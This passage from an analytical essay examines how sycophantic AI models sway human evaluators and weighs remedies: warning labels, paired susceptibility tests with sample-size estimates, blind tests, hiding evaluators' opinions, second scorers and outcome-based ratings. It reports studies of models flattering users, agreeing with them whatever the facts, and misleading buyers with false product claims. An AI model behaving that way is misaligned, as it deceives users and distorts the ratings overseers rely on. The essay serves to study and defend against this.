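| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
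| Willingness to make amends | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence on them. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain. Before the experiment, they decided to say that a warning had no meaningful effect on influence only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were in the right, the data don't rule this out for either warning, since the improvement could be as large as 0.19 for one and 0.20 for the other. For willingness to make amends, the data rule it out only for the longer warning.

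The warnings' effects on trust and on people's belief that they were right also differ less than they seem to. Performance trust fell by 0.11, which is statistically significant. Belief in being right fell by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09, but that drop isn't significant. The experiment doesn't show that warnings reduced trust more than belief in being right, although the larger drop in moral trust suggests they did.

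A bigger problem is that nobody in the experiment talked to a model that wasn't sycophantic, so the results can't show how much of the effect of sycophancy a warning removes. The live experiment by Cheng and colleagues allows a rough estimate, because their agreeable model had the same instructions. Compared with their critical model, it raised ratings by about 0.3 and people's belief that they were right by about 0.6. On those figures, the explicit warnings removed between a third and two-thirds of the extra trust but only about a seventh of the extra conviction, or about a third at the most favourable end of the confidence intervals. These fractions are only a guide, because the samples were different and the comparison was with a model that condemned people.

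For an ordinary user, the conviction matters because it determines whether they apologise. An evaluator also produces a rating, which the warnings did affect. The longer warning lowered the quality score by roughly 0.2 points on a 1-to-7 scale. If flattery had inflated the transport reviewer's score by half a point, a similar warning might remove somewhat less than half of the inflation.

If a warning leaves the evaluator almost as sure of the method as before, she could give the system a slightly lower score and still accept the report. The lower score might reassure her manager that the warning had worked. Ibrahim and colleagues make the related point that warnings may offer a false sense of protection.

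They suggest several explanations. A warning may affect only people's considered opinion of the AI, while sycophancy works through the feeling of being understood, which the banners did not reduce. This would fit Chan and Sengupta's finding that a pleasant first reaction to flattery outlasts the reasons for discounting it. A short explanation may also make people think they now understand how the system works, and so rely on it more.

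Other studies of warnings have had mixed results. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) also found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that short warnings cut the persuasive effect of AI by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%) in two experiments with 3,208 people. General warnings cut it by 46%.

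These results don't necessarily conflict. An AI that tries to persuade people usually argues against what they think, so a warning about persuasion gives them a reason to keep their opinion. A warning about sycophancy gives them a reason to doubt an opinion they already hold and have just heard praised, which most people would probably find much harder to accept. If so, warnings should protect evaluators better when a system argues against their objections than when it agrees with their approval.

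People can also resist an influence without becoming more aware of it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested four ways of protecting people from dark patterns (manipulative techniques that steer users toward a particular choice) in AI conversations. None of the four increased people's reported awareness of the manipulation, but one, which intervened as the manipulation occurred, reduced how often people went along with it.

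In the same experiment, people who trusted AI more complied more often (a correlation of 0.22) and reported less awareness of manipulation (−0.33). The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and they measured trust after the conversation, which could have changed it. Still, the pattern suggests that asking evaluators whether they noticed manipulation may miss those most susceptible to it.

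### Correcting by the right amount

A warning could also make an evaluator too suspicious and lead her to mark a system down for agreeing with her when she is right. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this happens, because the warned participants didn't rate an honest model. The lower scores in the table could be corrections that were too small, about right or too large.

Warning people about an AI model's limitations may make them more sceptical without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave high school students maths puzzles along with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text about ChatGPT's limitations. The text made them ignore correct recommendations more often but did not significantly reduce how often they followed wrong ones.

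One student in Bo and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake without any warning, but marked down a chatbot for deserved disagreement instead of deserved agreement. The corrective chatbot accurately told the student that the program was overfitting, meaning it had learned its training examples too closely. The student didn't believe this, ignored the suggested fix, and gave the chatbot a low score for reliability.

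Some evaluators may judge an answer's reliability by its tone. Three of the students associated an upbeat, agreeable manner with unreliable answers. Evaluators who judge this way would notice open flattery but miss a sycophantic answer as plain as "Yes, the comparison is fair", and they would penalise a system that was friendly and right.

Evaluators can also lose useful information by ignoring a system's agreement altogether. In the earlier example, the reviewer was 70% sure that a report was sound and needed to be 80% sure to accept it. If the system were as selective in agreeing as she believed, its agreement should raise her confidence to 87.5%. If she has learned to disregard all agreement, she stays at 70% and keeps checking a report she had good reason to accept. This only wastes some time, which may be reasonable if accepting a bad report would be dangerous.

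Correcting scores for flattery can do more harm than the flattery itself. The office accepted any report that scored at least 4. Flattery added 0.3 points to every score, which cut the share of rejected reports from 6.7% to 3.6%. If a warned reviewer took 0.3 points off every score, the share would return to 6.7%. If she took off a full point, it would rise to about 21%, and most of the additional rejections would be reports that deserved to pass. On a form that allows only whole numbers, a full point is the smallest deduction she can make. To get the average right, she would have to lower about three scores in ten by a point, and she has no obvious way to choose which.

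Deducting the same amount from every score to offset flattery doesn't help an evaluator compare two systems, even if the amount is right on average. Suppose one system flatters her, which adds 0.3 points to its score, and another agrees with her only when the evidence supports her. If she takes 0.3 points off both, the flattering system keeps its whole advantage, and the honest one scores lower than it should. When she only has to choose the better of two answers, as in most preference data, an equal deduction can't change her choice. She has to deduct more from undeserved agreement than from deserved agreement, which requires knowing whether she was right.

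## How an evaluator's susceptibility can be measured and limited

An office can estimate how much flattery changes a reviewer's scores without asking her, by having her score the same work with and without the flattery. Most tests of sycophancy in models make the same kind of comparison, because a sycophantic answer can look like an ordinary judgment on its own. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether it is wrong not to tip when collecting food. The model answered "no" in 14 of 15 neutral samples, but "yes" in 4 of 5 when the user added the opinion that it was wrong.

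### A paired test

At the transport office, a paired test could work like this:

1. The office collects reports whose quality it already knows, some good and some with a planted flaw, such as a comparison of winter with spring.
2. It prepares two conversations to go with each report. In one, the system praises the reviewer or agrees with her. In the other, it replies neutrally. The report itself stays the same.
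3. It decides at random which version she sees first.
4. She scores the first version and, several weeks later, the second, with ordinary work in between.
5. For each report, the office subtracts the score without flattery from the score with it. The average of these differences is her susceptibility.

The random order matters because she may become stricter or more tired as the test goes on. Praise and agreement need separate tests, since they can affect ratings differently. To test agreement, the office also has to ask for her opinion first and have a reply ready for whichever view she takes.

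Because the system agrees at random, its agreement carries no information about the report, and any points it adds are bias. A reviewer used to a more selective system might reasonably give agreement some weight. Her result would then show how she responds to a system that agrees regardless of the facts.

The office should check that the two versions differ as intended. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the mildly and strongly sycophantic versions of the model each validated users in 94.3% of replies, but the strongly sycophantic one accepted users' assumptions more often (71.6% compared with 58.8%). If a language model writes the test versions, both should be rewritten the same number of times. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote their answers twice so that accidental changes from rewriting would not appear only in the flattering version.

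The amount of praise used in a test also affects the result. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose with moderate validation and fell with heavy flattery. A test that used only heavy flattery could therefore make a reviewer look immune, or even hostile, to praise when a milder compliment would have raised the score she gave. It is probably safest to test with the amount of praise that the office's own system produces.

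The office could also record her verdicts, the flaws she finds and how long she spends checking. At the end, it could ask her how much she thinks the flattery changed her scores and compare her estimate with the measured difference. No published study seems to include this full test on appointed evaluators.

### How many pairs the test needs

The approximate number of pairs is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²,

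where d is the average difference the office wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. Cheng and colleagues' live experiment found a difference of 0.46 points in quality ratings. If s is 1.2, detecting a difference that large takes about 54 pairs.

Both inputs could be too optimistic. The 0.46 came from a comparison with a model that condemned people, so adding a compliment to a neutral reply may raise its score by less. The 1.2 is an assumption. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, as they seem to have had in that experiment, then 1.2 implies that a reviewer's two scores for the same report have a correlation of about 0.63. If the correlation were only 0.3, the test would need 102 pairs.

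| What the office wants to detect (s = 1.2) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.46 points | 54 |
| An average effect of 0.3 points | 126 |
| An average effect of 0.23 points | 214 |
| A gap of 0.46 points between two reviewers' susceptibilities | 107 for each |

At half an hour per report, an evaluator would need 54 hours to rate 54 pairs, and her result would still be uncertain by about 0.33 points in either direction. If her measured susceptibility were 0.46, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.79. With ten pairs, the uncertainty would be about 0.86 points in either direction, too much to tell whether flattery affects her at all.

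Susceptibility is much easier to measure in a pool of evaluators than in a single evaluator, because 54 people can each score one pair. The office can then estimate roughly how much flattery inflates its scores on average, but not whom it affects most. The average could also hide opposite reactions, if compliments please some reviewers and irritate others.

When the office has a few pairs from each person, it can estimate each person's susceptibility by moving their result toward the pool's average. Suppose the average is 0.46 and true susceptibilities have a standard deviation of 0.3. A reviewer whose measured susceptibility is 1.0 after ten pairs probably has a true susceptibility closer to 0.67.

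Measuring the effect on verdicts takes even larger samples, because a pass or fail contains less information than a score. Suppose reviewers catch 15% of bad reports only when flattery is absent and another 5% only when it is present, so flattery reduces the share they catch by ten percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 155 pairs of bad reports, not counting good ones.

### Tests the evaluator doesn't recognise

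A reviewer who recognises the test can ignore the compliments while it lasts and appear immune to flattery. If she recognised one in five test pairs and completely resisted the flattery in those, the test would measure a true effect of 0.46 as 0.37.

Forensic laboratories have the same difficulty when they test their analysts. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which could inflate their accuracy. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a laboratory in Houston disguised its tests. A division separate from the analysts invented names, addresses and case details. For drink-driving cases, it put blood with a known alcohol concentration into ordinary police kits, then submitted them through the police property room. Between 2015 and 2018,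 the laboratory submitted 973 such cases, and analysts identified 51 of them (about 5%) as tests. Analysts may have suspected other cases without saying so.

An office could hide test reports among real ones in the same way, but in a paired test, seeing the same bus report twice would be an obvious clue that it is a test. The office could instead use two different reports of equal quality, though the differences between them would add noise and require more pairs. It could also tell reviewers in advance that some of their work will be tests, without saying which.

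### An audit of raters' working conditions

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for a related bias. They suspect that people who rate AI answers under prolonged stress come to prefer answers that validate feelings immediately and unconditionally. They distinguish this from sycophancy because the cause would be the rater's own condition, such as mood or attention, regardless of what the user believes.

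The audit examines a model's answers and, despite its name, records nothing about raters. It gives the model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions. It measures features of the answers, such as how many validating phrases they contain, how early the validation comes and how it compares with practical advice. If stressed raters had shaped the model, its answers to distressed users should contain an unusual amount of early, unconditional validation.

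Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet reported any data. Their planned pilot would collect five answers to each prompt from three training stages of one small model, 3,000 answers in all, mainly to check that the measurements are reliable. They acknowledge that even a clear result would not show that raters' stress was the cause. For flattery, the audit could at most show that a model had become more validating during training, but it couldn't identify which evaluators flattery had influenced.

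Their list of the records needed for a causal test is more useful here. It includes each rater's choices over time, working conditions and exposure to distressing material. Companies usually keep these records private. An office could keep similar records for its own reviewers and note whether the system had praised or agreed with them. It could then check whether flattery sways the same reviewer more at the end of a long day.

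Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share. Raters who work under shared conditions also provide less independent information than their number suggests, so a test needs a larger sample. In the framework, if groups of m raters have judgments that correlate at ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the office tested teams of nine with a correlation of 0.1, it would need about 97 pairs instead of 54. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate AI answers.

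### Keeping the evaluator's opinion from the model

A reviewer can avoid some unearned agreement by not telling the model their opinion. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They wrote 40 debatable questions and turned each into statements of varying certainty. Replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than replies to the questions, which showed almost none. The more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the replies were.

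Having a second model rewrite each statement as a question before the first model answered reduced sycophancy more than telling the first model not to be sycophantic. *SWAY* (2026), which tested six models, found that such an instruction could even increase sycophancy.

An opinion can sway a model's answer even when the user phrases it as a question or follows it with one. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before a neutral question raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points, with increases in 105 of the models. Sounding unsure didn't reduce agreement either. In 103 models, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?"

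Many newer models agreed with users less when a question included "right?" than when it was neutral, but they still deferred when the user stated the same preference outright. Parikh warns that developers may have trained models against phrases like "right?", so a test that always uses the same wording could make a model seem to have stopped deferring to users when it hasn't.

For the bus report, "Does this comparison show that the scheme reduced delays?" would be a better question than "I'm inclined to accept this. Is the method sound?" Hiding the reviewer's opinion probably matters much more than hiding her job title. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), older models agreed with users' stated incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and the expertise users claimed changed a model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. Starting a new conversation with no stored profile should also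 help, since profiles made inappropriate agreement more common in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests.

Of the precautions, this one has the best evidence of changing what the model writes. It may also improve evaluators' verdicts, but that is only a reasonable inference. Dubois and colleagues studied single messages on questions without clear answers and used language models to score the replies.

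Hiding a reviewer's opinion from the model can also hide useful information. If she thinks the method is sound because an appendix makes the same comparison for the previous year, the model needs to know about the appendix to assess her argument. *SWAY* similarly points out that a model that ignored everything its users said would score well on sycophancy without being useful. A sensible compromise is to give the model the evidence first and the reviewer's conclusion only after it has answered. Dubois and colleagues also warn that automatic rewriting could change what a user meant or remove reassurance where it was appropriate.

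### Removing praise and setting criteria first

An office could keep a reviewer from being flattered by deleting remarks about her before she scores a report. No experiment seems to have measured how much this would change scores. *FIGS* (2026) instructs a language model acting as a judge to label inflated or unsolicited praise separately from other kinds of sycophancy, so automatic removal looks feasible, but the instructions don't show how reliably such a filter would work during a review.

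Deleting praise doesn't remove agreement, and Sun's experiment suggests that agreement can be more credible without compliments. A filter might also delete praise that is deserved and informative, such as "You were right to question the baseline," which shows the reviewer which part of the report needs attention. If the office also judges the system's manner, it needs an unedited copy for that separate score.

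Before opening a report, the reviewer could also write down what it must contain, such as a correction for the season. She could record a provisional verdict before talking to the system and check later whether the conversation had changed her mind. Recchia and colleagues mention a similar possible remedy for confirmation bias, which is to delay showing people an AI system's answer.

The case for either step as a defence against flattery rests on reasoning, and the closest evidence is discouraging because flattery still correlated slightly with ratings in structured job interviews. Fixed criteria can also make a reviewer overlook a flaw nobody anticipated, so she should be free to add a criterion later, as long as she records when and why.

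### A second scorer

Someone the model has never addressed could score the same report. The model has had no chance to compliment this person or repeat their opinions. Evidence is mixed on whether onlookers resist flattery aimed at someone else, so the second scorer should see the report without the conversation.

The Houston laboratory uses a similar procedure for some firearms cases. Normally, a second examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusions. In what Hundl and colleagues call blind verification, the second examiner sees neither, and the two discuss their results only after a manager has reviewed both. Hundl and colleagues describe the procedure but don't test whether it reduces errors, so its value against flattery is again an inference.

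A second review roughly doubles the work. The office could limit it to reports near the pass mark, where a small shift matters most, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would also help check the first reviewer with little extra work. If her scores exceed her colleague's mainly when the system has praised her, flattery is a likely reason, although the system may also praise her more when the report is good. Replacing the colleague with an AI judge could be worse, since AI judges may favour agreeable answers more than people do.

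### Checking ratings against outcomes

Evaluators can learn whether they rated a chatbot too highly by seeing how its advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with 200 people who used a chatbot to choose products such as televisions. Participants could learn about the products' features only by asking the chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

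The participants used one of two versions of the same model. Liang and colleagues had trained one on ratings given immediately after a conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. True utility, the third measure in the table, was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
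|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings barely showed that one chatbot was much worse. For the model trained on immediate ratings, these first ratings did not reliably correlate with how well people had chosen. This changed once people learned the outcome, which is direct evidence that later checks can expose inflated ratings. However, the worse chatbot misled people with false or overly optimistic claims about products rather than with compliments, and an AI model supplied the ratings used in training.

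Outcomes are harder to use at the transport office, which may act on a report long before it learns whether the scheme worked. It may also learn little about reports it rejected, just as participants who bought nothing got no new information. A single outcome can also mislead, because a report that ignored the winter months could still be right that the scheme worked. The office would need to follow many reports and compare those accepted after flattering conversations with those accepted after neutral ones. If the conclusions of reports accepted after flattery turned out wrong more often, and both groups had been equally difficult to judge, the reviewers had probably been too lenient or checked too little.
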